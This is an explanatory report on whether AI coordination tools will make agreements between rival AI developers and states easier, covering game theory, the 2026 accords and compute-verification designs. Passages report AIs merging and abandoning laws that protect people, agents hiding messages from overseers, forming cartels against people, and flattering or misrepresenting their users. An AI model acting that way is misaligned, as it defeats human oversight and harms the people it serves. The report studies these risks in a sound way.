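# Will AI Tools Make Agreement Between Rivals Easier Later Than It Is Now?

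## What does it take for rivals to reach and keep an agreement?

Rivals sometimes agree to hold back from something each could gain by doing alone, on the understanding that the others will hold back too. Arms-control treaties, fishing quotas and limits on greenhouse gases are examples. Companies and governments that build artificial intelligence compete for customers, talent and, in some cases, military power. People in and around the field dispute whether these rivals can agree to limit that competition, and whether they should try now or wait.

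One argument for seeking an agreement now concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps on behalf of a person, company or state. Suppose that many firms hand their purchasing, pricing and research to agents, and that armed forces do something similar with planning. A firm that keeps people in charge of those decisions will probably act more slowly and pay more for each one, and it may lose its market to firms that do not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists a process of this sort among the catastrophic risks of AI. Even if every system does what its user intends and nobody wants to lose control, competition can lead people to rely on AI more and more, until they no longer control their institutions. Some people therefore urge governments and companies to agree on limits before large numbers of agents compete on their behalf. Industry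 leaders disagree about the pace of AI development. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Others reply that the same technology will supply coordination tools, meaning AI systems that help parties find, check or keep an agreement. These tools might negotiate, forecast consequences, verify compliance or make promises harder to break. Agreements to restrain competition would then be easier to reach once the tools mature than they are now. This report calls this the easier-later claim. Judging it requires knowing what stops rivals from agreeing.

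### Why rivals miss deals that would help them both

Some of the obstacles are what economists call transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, bargaining over terms and enforcing the result. Ronald Coase's argument that parties will reach an efficient deal when these costs are zero is one root of the claim that agreement will be easier later. The few companies at the frontier of AI can easily find one another, and their main difficulty is enforcement. All three steps are hard for the thousands of firms that only use AI agents.

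Transaction costs do not explain why parties who know each other well and have good reason to talk still end up in fights that both regret. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have done better to accept beforehand whatever settlement the fighting finally produces. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders miss such a settlement, and he gave two main answers.

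One obstacle to agreement is private information, together with a reason to misstate it. A government knows more than its rival does about its own weapons and its willingness to use them. Its rival can't simply take its word, because a weak government would also claim to be strong to get better terms. Each side therefore discounts what the other says, and one may hold out for more than the other will concede. AI developers are in much the same position. A company knows how advanced its unreleased systems are, and it gains in bargaining if others believe they are more advanced.

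The other answer is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Fearon's main case is a shift in power. A rising state can offer its declining rival generous terms today, but nobody can hold it to those terms once it is strong, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Better information doesn't solve this problem, because neither side is mistaken. This matters for the claim that AI tools will make agreement easier later, since revealing facts and making promises binding solve different problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find a commitment problem in AI. If governments believe that advanced AI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a motive to attack before a rival gets it, especially when the rival cannot credibly promise to leave that power unused.

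Fearon also considered prizes that the parties cannot divide, but thought these less of a barrier because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Even with compensation, two parties can still disagree over how much each should get. They may both prefer any of a dozen deals to no deal and still fail to settle on one, because some deals favour one side and some favour the other.

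Larger groups bring free-riding, in which a party benefits from everyone else's restraint without practising any. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper that draws together older game theory, explains that as a group grows, each member gains less from its own restraint, while the temptation to defect stays as large as it was. The paper also reviews the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that some communities manage shared resources well. They tend to be small groups with clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor one another and penalties that start mild and rise. Monitoring recurs in nearly every account of successful cooperation. When rivals have signed an agreement, checking whether a party is keeping it is usually called verification.

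### Two rivals, with numbers

A small example makes these obstacles precise. A and B are rival companies or states, and each decides whether to restrain itself or to race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each rival, with A's number first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, whose definition Dasdan adopts, stressed that the dilemma persists even when everybody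 understands it perfectly.

If a lone racer gets 2 instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, A does best by matching B's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Neither party gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, but each needs assurance that the other will restrain. With a chance *q* that B restrains, A expects 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so restraint is better when *q* exceeds 1/2. A credible public statement might raise *q* that far, whereas in the social dilemma a statement doesn't change A's best choice.

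Researchers disagree about which of the two games AI developers are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not the dominant choice. On the view they oppose, mutual restraint gives each side 3, a lone racer gets 4 and its victim 0, and two racers get 2 each, which makes the game a social dilemma. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring dominance. With these revised numbers, racing still does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a party with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. Their argument therefore depends heavily on another of their claims, that a country which holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to race. They also note, without building on it, that a catastrophe may be worse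 than losing to a rival, in which case it could be better to hold back even when a race is already under way.

Leaders decide whether to cooperate based on the payoffs they believe they face. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the US president described AI as a contest with China that has no "second place". He said of cooperation, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Reassurance about China's intentions would not give someone who sees the payoffs that way a reason to cooperate.

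Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose A has probability *p* of catching B's cheating within the response window, the period between a secret breach and the point at which the breach becomes decisive. If A catches B, A goes back to racing and B gets 1 instead of 5. B can then expect 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*, from cheating, compared with 3 from honesty, so cheating has no advantage once *p* reaches 1/2. The deterrence condition is that the other side must detect cheating often enough, and respond strongly enough, that the cheater gains nothing by it. A stronger response allows a lower detection rate. If the penalty left a detected cheater with 0, a rate of 2/5 would be enough. False alarms raise the required rate because they make honesty less rewarding. If a quarter of honest periods end in a mistaken accusation and a return to racing, honesty yields only 2.5 on average,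 and the required rate under the original penalty rises to 5/8.

Each side must also gain more from the agreement than it loses through monitoring, which is called the participation condition. Agreement raises each side's payoff from 1 to 3, so its combined burden from inspectors, equipment, delay and exposed secrets must be less than 2. Inspections thorough enough to catch every breach may fail this condition because they reveal so much that neither side will admit the inspectors.

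How the rivals divide the benefits of an agreement affects both conditions. Suppose they can make payments to each other and settle on 4 for A and 2 for B. Both still prefer this to racing. But B now gets only 2 by complying, so deterring it from cheating takes a detection rate of 3/4, and it will spend no more than 1 on monitoring. An unequal agreement therefore needs closer monitoring, and the party with the smaller share has more reason to cheat and less reason to pay for monitoring. Private information also matters, because B gains by pretending that it would do well in a race and holding out for a larger share.

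Repeated interaction can partly substitute for monitoring. If A and B meet repeatedly, see each other's moves and never cooperate again after a breach, restraint is stable as long as each gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. Dasdan points out that such results assume patient players, a game without a known end and moves that everyone can observe. If a breach gives one side lasting dominance, the other side has no later round in which to punish it.

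AI can change two numbers in this example, the detection rate *p* and the cheater's prize *T*. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1), so a prize of 5 requires a detection rate of 1/2, a prize of 9 requires 3/4, and a prize of 41 requires 19/20. AI systems might raise the detection rate by going through computing records or satellite images faster than people can, but the same skills might help a cheater forge those records. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes a remark by UN Secretary-General António Guterres about AI-made falsehoods that also applies to forged records: "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace."

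The prize could also rise or fall. If AI systems speed up AI research, a secret lead of a few months might grow into a very large one, which would raise the prize and shorten the response window. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect a smaller prize. Followers can often catch up with fewer resources than leaders need to advance, and well-resourced states can steal a leader's model. They also expect that a government facing domination would resort to sabotage, which would make a long lead hard to keep.

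Whether an agreement holds depends on how the chance of detection and the prize for cheating change together. Suppose better tools raise the chance of detection from 1/2 to 7/10 while the prize rises from 5 to 9. A cheater then expects 3.4, more than the 3 from honesty, so an agreement that just held under the old tools fails under the better ones. Evidence that AI improves verification is therefore not enough to show that agreement will be easier later. On the pessimistic side, Dasdan judges AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons, partly on the grounds that verification is impossible. That part of the comparison will become outdated if coordination tools change what outsiders can verify.

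### What rivals have agreed on by late 2026

The claim that agreement will be easier later uses the present as its baseline. In the second half of 2026, governments and companies issued several declarations, accords and appeals about AI, most of which deal with testing and incident reporting. None combines a way to detect a breach in time with a set penalty for committing one, and the two-rival example requires both.

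The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is the most detailed. According to the text reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, even during training. They will support tests by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. All signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities establish or recognise, so those authorities determine how demanding the promise is. The signers also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but do not specify how they will provide them. They "recognize the value" of strengthening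 existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines or penalties.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Counts of the signers differ. The Dutch page lists nine governments and nine companies, but two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (allAfrica, 2026). He also argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles. This is only a proposal so far, but in the terms of the example it is the most consequential idea connected with the Call, because it would penalize staying out.

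Google and Meta did sign an accord at the White House on 29 September, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. According to Rugaber and colleagues, each company will set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. These steps are voluntary, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The companies already take some of these steps or had previously promised to, so complying may take little extra effort. In either game, competitors need reassurance, and an audit that reports to a company's own board gives them little.

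The two leading AI powers have agreed to less in writing. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two governments agreed in September to create a line of communication for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Such a channel can lengthen the response window a little, since each side may hear of trouble sooner, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" alone doesn't commit anyone to anything specific.

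The most ambitious texts are requests. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers, none from the United States or China, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross a threshold. Such an institution would directly address the detection rate, but the signers did not commit to creating it.

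At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on UN members to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop it within a year. The appeal is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so it will be up to his successor to press for it.

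## Why might agreement be easier after AI agents spread?

In 2019 Eli Tyre, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked whether coordination on AI gets easier or harder over time. He had in mind an agreement among teams able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The teams would all hold off on building it until they knew how to make it safe. Tyre found such an agreement implausible at the time.

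Tyre gave two reasons to expect coordination to get harder. Computing becomes cheaper every year, so if its cost keeps most groups out, more of them will be able to try. The number of serious developers would probably grow too. He was fairly confident that if anyone built AGI within a year it would be DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, but he expected many well-funded competitors fifteen years later. The range of companies in the White House accord shows that many had appeared in half that time.

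Tyre thought agreement could become easier as concern about AI spreads, since rivals who all believe they would lose from a disaster have a shared reason to avoid it. He also thought reliable lie detection would help enormously. Better surveillance could make secret projects easier to find, but he had doubts about it because methods of evasion might improve faster. Better computer security would let a company delay without fearing that a competitor would steal its work, but he had doubts about this too, because people are usually the weak point.

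The best replies gave reasons on both sides. As safety research matures, people who ask developers to wait can name the problem that must be solved first, which makes the request more persuasive. But governments also learn what AI is worth from impressive demonstrations, and a government that thought about AGI as the leading laboratories do might start its own Manhattan Project. Another reply was that people give up a distant benefit more readily than an imminent one, which favours early agreement. But they also discount distant dangers, so the overall effect could favour either early or late agreement. The appeals of late 2026 and the talk of a contest with China fit reasons on both sides.

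Tyre's list left out AI itself as an aid to coordination. The easier-later claim gives it the central role.

### The premises

At its strongest, the claim rests on eight premises.

1. Rivals often miss agreements because finding partners, bargaining, checking and enforcing cost too much, or because neither side can believe the other.
2. AI negotiators will find acceptable terms that people miss, and will find them faster and more cheaply.
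3. AI inspection will catch more cheating while exposing fewer secrets.
4. AI systems, and the hardware they run on, will let parties make promises that they cannot later break at a profit.
5. AI agents will keep to the agreements their users make, and will cooperate with other agents without letting those agents exploit them.
6. Better forecasts will show rivals what they stand to lose by racing and narrow their disagreement about who would win.
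7. The tools will mature before competition makes restraint too costly, and will help more than new rivals and bigger prizes hurt.
8. Enough parties will have the tools, and nobody will be able to turn them against the rest.

The claim doesn't depend on all of these premises in every case. Two companies that trust each other's word but can't settle on terms need better negotiation, while two states that agree on terms but suspect each other of cheating need better inspection. The first premise and the last two always matter, because no tool will help rivals who simply want incompatible things, and a tool that arrives late or serves only one side may make matters worse.

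The premises also don't imply anything about what to do now. Someone can accept all eight and still want an agreement today, because an imperfect one might keep the race slow enough for the tools to arrive.

### Cheap agreement among the AIs themselves

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) thinks AIs will probably coordinate with one another with less effort, and on a larger scale, than people can, which could make agreement easier. One way would be to merge. This assumes that each AI's goals take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Two AIs with functions *U*₁ and *U*₂ could build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of the two, *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, and hand it everything they control, leaving no separate party to break the deal.

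An earlier message by Dai, *trade or merge?* (2008), compared this with the choices companies face. Companies that trade with each other pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each lacks information the other has. Companies that merge avoid some of those costs, but find it harder to keep everyone in the larger firm working towards the owners' goals. Merging might suit AIs much better than companies, presumably because a successor built to pursue a goal needs less supervision than a staff of people.

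Merging doesn't solve the bargaining problem, because the two AIs would still have to choose *w*, which decides how much each of them gets. Defenders of the idea reply that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle, and they illustrate this with an example. Suppose A and B both know that A would win a war nine times in ten, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and giving A the victory on nine of its faces. But if B wins the roll, A can attack anyway and win nine times in ten. B's chance of defeat would rise from 90% to 99%, so B has good reason to refuse unless something binds A to the result. Because of this commitment problem, the argument needs separate premises about forecasting and about binding promises.

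Present AI systems cannot merge in this way, and their ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually. Dai also did not present the idea as good news. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people should try to preserve today's legal institutions, because AIs that used law to keep the peace among themselves would probably respect human property under the same law. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves, and so would have no reason to keep the laws that protect people. He also saw a safety problem, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't, and it might lose out to AIs that are free to combine. Easier agreement among AIs would help human rivals only if the AIs kept acting on their behalf.

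### Coase and the delivery truck

A more hopeful version of the claim starts with bargaining between people. In 1960, Coase argued that when one party's activity harms another and bargaining is costless, the two will settle on the arrangement that produces the most value, whichever of them holds the legal right at the start. He knew that bargaining is costly in practice, and much of his argument concerned the consequences.

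In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could remove most of the cost of bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck approaches a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's AI agent has broadcast a price for driving past the house, and the neighbours' agents have done the same. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of another route, then pays the "clean air fee" or takes the other route. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, the agents drop the price for her.

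To illustrate Coase's argument with invented numbers, suppose the fumes do £5 of harm to the street as a whole, and the residents have a right to clean air. If a detour would cost the company £3, the truck takes the detour. If it would cost £8, the company pays the residents between £5 and £8 and drives through, which leaves both better off than a ban would. If the company instead has the right to use the street, the residents pay it between £3 and £5 to take the £3 detour, but put up with the fumes if the detour would cost £8. The truck takes the same route under either rule, and only the payments differ.

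These deals are worth £2 or £3 to the two sides together. If contacting every household and agreeing terms costs £40, nobody will bother, and the council must either ban all trucks or allow them all. A deal goes ahead only when its joint gain exceeds its transaction cost, so agents that cut the cost to a few pence would make a very large number of small deals possible. They would make much less difference to great powers, whose treaties are already worth far more than the cost of diplomats and lawyers.

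Krier also considers holdouts. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each of them can demand an absurd price. He suggests that the homeowners privately enter their minimum prices into software, which turns them into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same amount. An owner who overstates their minimum then risks losing the sale. This is a weaker safeguard than Krier suggests, because the owner with the highest minimum may set the price for everyone and can still gain by inflating it. He also proposes taxing owners on whatever value they claim, which makes exaggeration expensive.

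Krier concedes several limits. Somebody must first decide whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours a right to make noise, and that choice determines who ends up richer. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. State courts must still enforce contracts, for example if the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay. Rulers who can go back on their own promises pose a harder problem, since no court can compel them. People also cannot bargain over catastrophic risks, because someone who intends to release a pathogen does not want payment, so Krier leaves the prevention of such acts to the state.

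These concessions matter a great deal for agreements to restrain AI, because rival states have no common court and the danger that most worries advocates of restraint is a catastrophe. Krier suggests that fast coordination between agents could help a state manage such dangers, and that agents might one day help with disputes between states. But he expects adoption to begin with office thermostats and household chores.

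### What happens when offers cost almost nothing

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to digital markets. They argue that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Standard bargaining models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An agent's main constraint is computing power, so it can start earlier, bargain with many parties at once and keep going for longer. In one example, an agent begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. This patience helps agents find good terms, but it also removes one of the pressures to settle.

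Agents could also make practical some procedures that economists have long admired but seldom been able to apply. One is deferred acceptance, which can match applicants with employers, for example. Each applicant applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and this continues until every applicant has a place or has run out of choices. In the final matching, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. People find it tiring to produce the long rankings this method needs, but an agent could derive them from a description of what they want in ordinary language.

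AI agents might also let rivals ask questions without giving away information about themselves. A job applicant may hesitate to ask about maternity leave because the question reveals something about them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and report only the relevant answers, so that asking reveals nothing about the person who asked. Governments have similar worries, because asking about a particular weapon can reveal what they already know.

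The paper's main warning is about congestion. Suppose an application has one chance in a thousand of winning a job worth £2,000 to the applicant, so sending it is worth £2 on average. An applicant who must spend £10 worth of time on the letter won't apply. If an agent can write it for a penny, she will, and so will everyone in her position, even though the employer may spend £5 reading each letter. Each applicant acts sensibly but the group as a whole loses, so easy communication creates its own social dilemma. The employer could have an agent read the letters, but a letter that takes no effort to write would no longer show that the applicant cares about the job.

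Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by verifying identities and charging for actions that used to be free. Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for crawling their pages. Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question. They note that many economists predicted the internet would make prices for the same goods converge, because shoppers could compare them easily, but this largely didn't happen.

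Diplomacy could become congested too. Governments show they are serious partly by using scarce resources, such as a leader's time. A thousand treaty drafts from a rival's agents would not show that the rival was serious, and someone would have to work out which drafts it meant.

### Forethought's programme of tools

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series on tools that could help fulfil these hopes. The tools would help people judge what is true, make better personal decisions, forecast, coordinate, and share information without losing control of it. The series aims to encourage people to build them soon.

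A companion piece, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes six coordination tools, ordered roughly from most to least achievable with present technology.

| Tool | How it would work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | An AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they agree and disagree, and revises proposals until most can accept one | Users who lie or manipulate the system |
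| Automated negotiation | Each party's AI delegate bargains through a neutral mediator that can hear confidential information | Security too weak for high stakes; delegates that flatter their users |
| Easy arbitration | Contracts send disputes to an AI adjudicator, which gathers evidence, explains its ruling and can release money held in escrow | Conflicting evidence about real events; proof of neutrality; recognition by courts |
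| Background networking | AI assistants look for people who could usefully trade or join forces, and put them in touch | Surveillance if the data are open, collusion if they are secret |
| Structured transparency | AI systems compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and report mismatches | Doctored records; false accusations; the need for new laws |
| Confidential monitoring | An AI auditor examines one party's data, answers agreed questions for the other party and then deletes the data | A need for very high reliability; fabricated evidence |

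Forethought puts confidential monitoring last in the order, which is bad for rivals who distrust each other because monitoring is the tool that addresses both the deterrence condition and the participation condition. Companies will pay for faster meetings and cheaper negotiations, but the market may underfund monitoring, since it may need large investments at the start and many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Forethought therefore sees a role for governments and philanthropists. It also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses.

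Forethought also warns that the tools could help people coordinate for bad ends, such as AI companies colluding against the rest of society or a small group planning a coup. It wants to promote only "defense-favoured" versions, which would help the public protect itself more than they help conspirators, but says it doesn't yet know which versions those are. It expects the benefits to outweigh the harms if developers choose carefully.

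### A British attempt to build them

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a programme with a similar vision. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) cites both Krier and Shahidi and colleagues, and reuses Krier's delivery truck example. It calls for AI agents that can find partners, negotiate and verify on people's behalf without routing everything through one company's platform. ARIA says the programme has nearly £50 million.

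ARIA divides an agent's work into four steps. The agent first turns its user's vague wishes into a precise policy, such as which medical data the agent may share. It then negotiates a common policy with the other party's agent and selects or designs a security procedure to carry it out. Finally, it gives its user a report they can check. ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and the design of security procedures.

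ARIA is especially interested in what it calls "AI advantage", meaning dealings that people could not have with one another. An agent might let another agent read its code and simulate its behaviour, or use cryptography to bind itself to a future action. It might also prove that it has deleted a person's financial history, which people today have to trust a lender to do. ARIA's list of advantages also includes hiding messages from overseers. That would make collusion easier, and ARIA lists agents forming cartels against people as one of the programme's risks.

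The work has three tracks. One pays for open-source tools and another for fundamental research, with ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offering grants of £100,000 to £3 million. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, a preliminary project by Marro and his colleagues, examined whether agents that don't trust one another can design, negotiate and follow their own rules of interaction. The third track is the Arena, a physical site where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments and selling real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses.

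A contest against paid attackers is a much better test than a demonstration among friendly parties, since rivals will attack any tool that restrains them. ARIA plans to open the Arena in early 2027, so it has produced no evidence yet. The programme also assumes that researchers can make progress on coordination while others work on making agents capable and faithful to their users. That seems reasonable for building secure channels, but a secure channel is of little use if an agent misrepresents what its user wants.

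### Who wants to build early, and who wants to wait

The strongest believers in these tools do not advise waiting for them. Forethought thinks some coordination tools may be close to necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI, because competition will otherwise push developers to race. It wants people to start now, partly because users will need years of experience with an AI arbitrator or mediator before they rely on it for important decisions.

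80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, warns in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that waiting for the tools could mean getting them after AGI has arrived, when it may be too late to avert a catastrophe. It notes that inventions can take a long time to come into use. The technology behind mRNA vaccines had been shown to work by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines based on it arrived only in late 2020. Getting good verification tools even a few months sooner might allow developers to agree on important safety commitments before they build dangerous systems.

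One objection is that companies will build the tools anyway because they can sell them. 80,000 Hours partly agrees and advises people to work on tools with weak commercial demand. Another objection is that work on planning and forecasting tools could speed up dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours thinks this effect is small compared with the billions already going into AI, but it recommends avoiding the riskiest applications. It also sees no conflict between building tools and slowing AI development. Anyone can start building a tool without the consent that a slowdown needs from officials or companies.

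Krier comes closest to treating future tools as a reason not to impose limits early. He objects to the assumption that only central control can manage AGI and argues that AI could strengthen other ways of governing it. But he leaves catastrophic risks to the state, so his essay gives governments no reason to postpone an agreement about those risks.

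## Can AI let rivals check each other without giving away secrets?

An agreement needs little trust if each side can watch the other closely enough to catch cheating in time. Rivals have seldom allowed such monitoring, however. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, mostly without agreed limits. The paper argues that rivals resist inspection because the access that proves a state is complying can also show its rival how to attack it.

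### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In their model, monitoring must deter the first state from arming, but it must also reveal so little about other matters that the second state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

We can add this second requirement to the two-rival example, where A had to catch B's cheating at least half the time. Suppose A also learns things from inspecting B that would help it in a race. If A abandons the deal and both sides race, A now gets 1 + *cp* instead of 1, where *p* is the detection rate and *c* measures how much useful information the inspections reveal. A keeps the deal only while 1 + *cp* is no more than 3. If *c* is 3, any detection rate between 1/2 and 2/3 will support a deal. If *c* is 5, the rate cannot exceed 2/5, which is too low to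 deter B, so no deal is possible. A technology that cut *c* from 5 to 2.5 would raise the limit to 4/5 and make a deal possible, even if it detected nothing new.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspection exposes nothing of military use, because the inspected state can allow as much inspection as it takes to remove the incentive to cheat, however strong that incentive is.

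Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took this obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

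Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so any limit would have required inspectors inside them. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have seen how far its military stocks had run down.

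Limits on AI are hard to verify, which makes it more like aircraft than battleships. The same chips can serve customers and train new models, and an inspector who reads a developer's code to check on a training run sees what rivals most want to steal.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state has complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating honestly and to keep what it saw secret from the other side, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a good reason for doubt. Human inspectors also remember what they see, such as the layout of a palace. A machine could run a program that both sides have approved, examine the evidence, and answer yes or no. Its operators could then wipe everything else from its memory. In the example, this would lower *c* without lowering *p*.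 The difficulty is proving to both sides that the machine does only this.

### Counting chips and auditing data centres

The most mature design hardly uses AI. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or software. Under an agreement, each state would declare its data centres and register the chips inside. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register, and cameras would show whether anyone moved them. Inspectors would then check what the chips are running.

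*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of verification measures and estimates how long each would take to develop. It finds that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

| Measure | Development time, as estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year |
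| Inspectors who count chips | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored entrances and perimeters | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor and enclosure fitted to existing chips | 1–2 years, plus about a year to make and install |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |
| Chips that prove their approximate location | 2–4 years |
| Proof that the model tested is the model in use | 1–4 years |
| AI systems that review secret material | 1–4 years |

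Scher and Thiergart rated the last two as only moderately feasible. The estimates also assume that someone funds the work, so the later entries may be no closer to ready than they were two years ago.

One way to check what a chip has been doing is for its operator to log its computations and for inspectors to repeat a sample of them in a data centre that both sides trust. Another is to group chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry written answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data that pods would need to train a large model together. Inspectors can check the cabling without seeing any code. But the slow connections could also obstruct permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might need less data to pass between pods.

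*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world. The device removes features of the traffic, such as its exact timing, that could carry hidden messages. It then turns each record of the traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and sends only the hashes over a cable to the inspecting side. The operator can monitor that cable through a passive optical splitter, which copies the light without computing anything, and confirm that nothing else leaves. Later the inspecting side picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching records to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing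 the misreporting.

The device makes it hard to send the results of a secret computation out through the monitored cables, but it doesn't directly prevent the computation. Guards must still make sure that there are no other connections. The inspecting side also needs the secure facility, which has to repeat AI computations that don't always give exactly the same result twice. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

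These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They judge the first two technically feasible, leaving aside law and politics. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site. New chips are easy to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

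Finding hidden chips is the first inspection task to fail as the number of chips needed to violate an agreement falls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, using public sources, so inspectors with legal powers would find more. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner.

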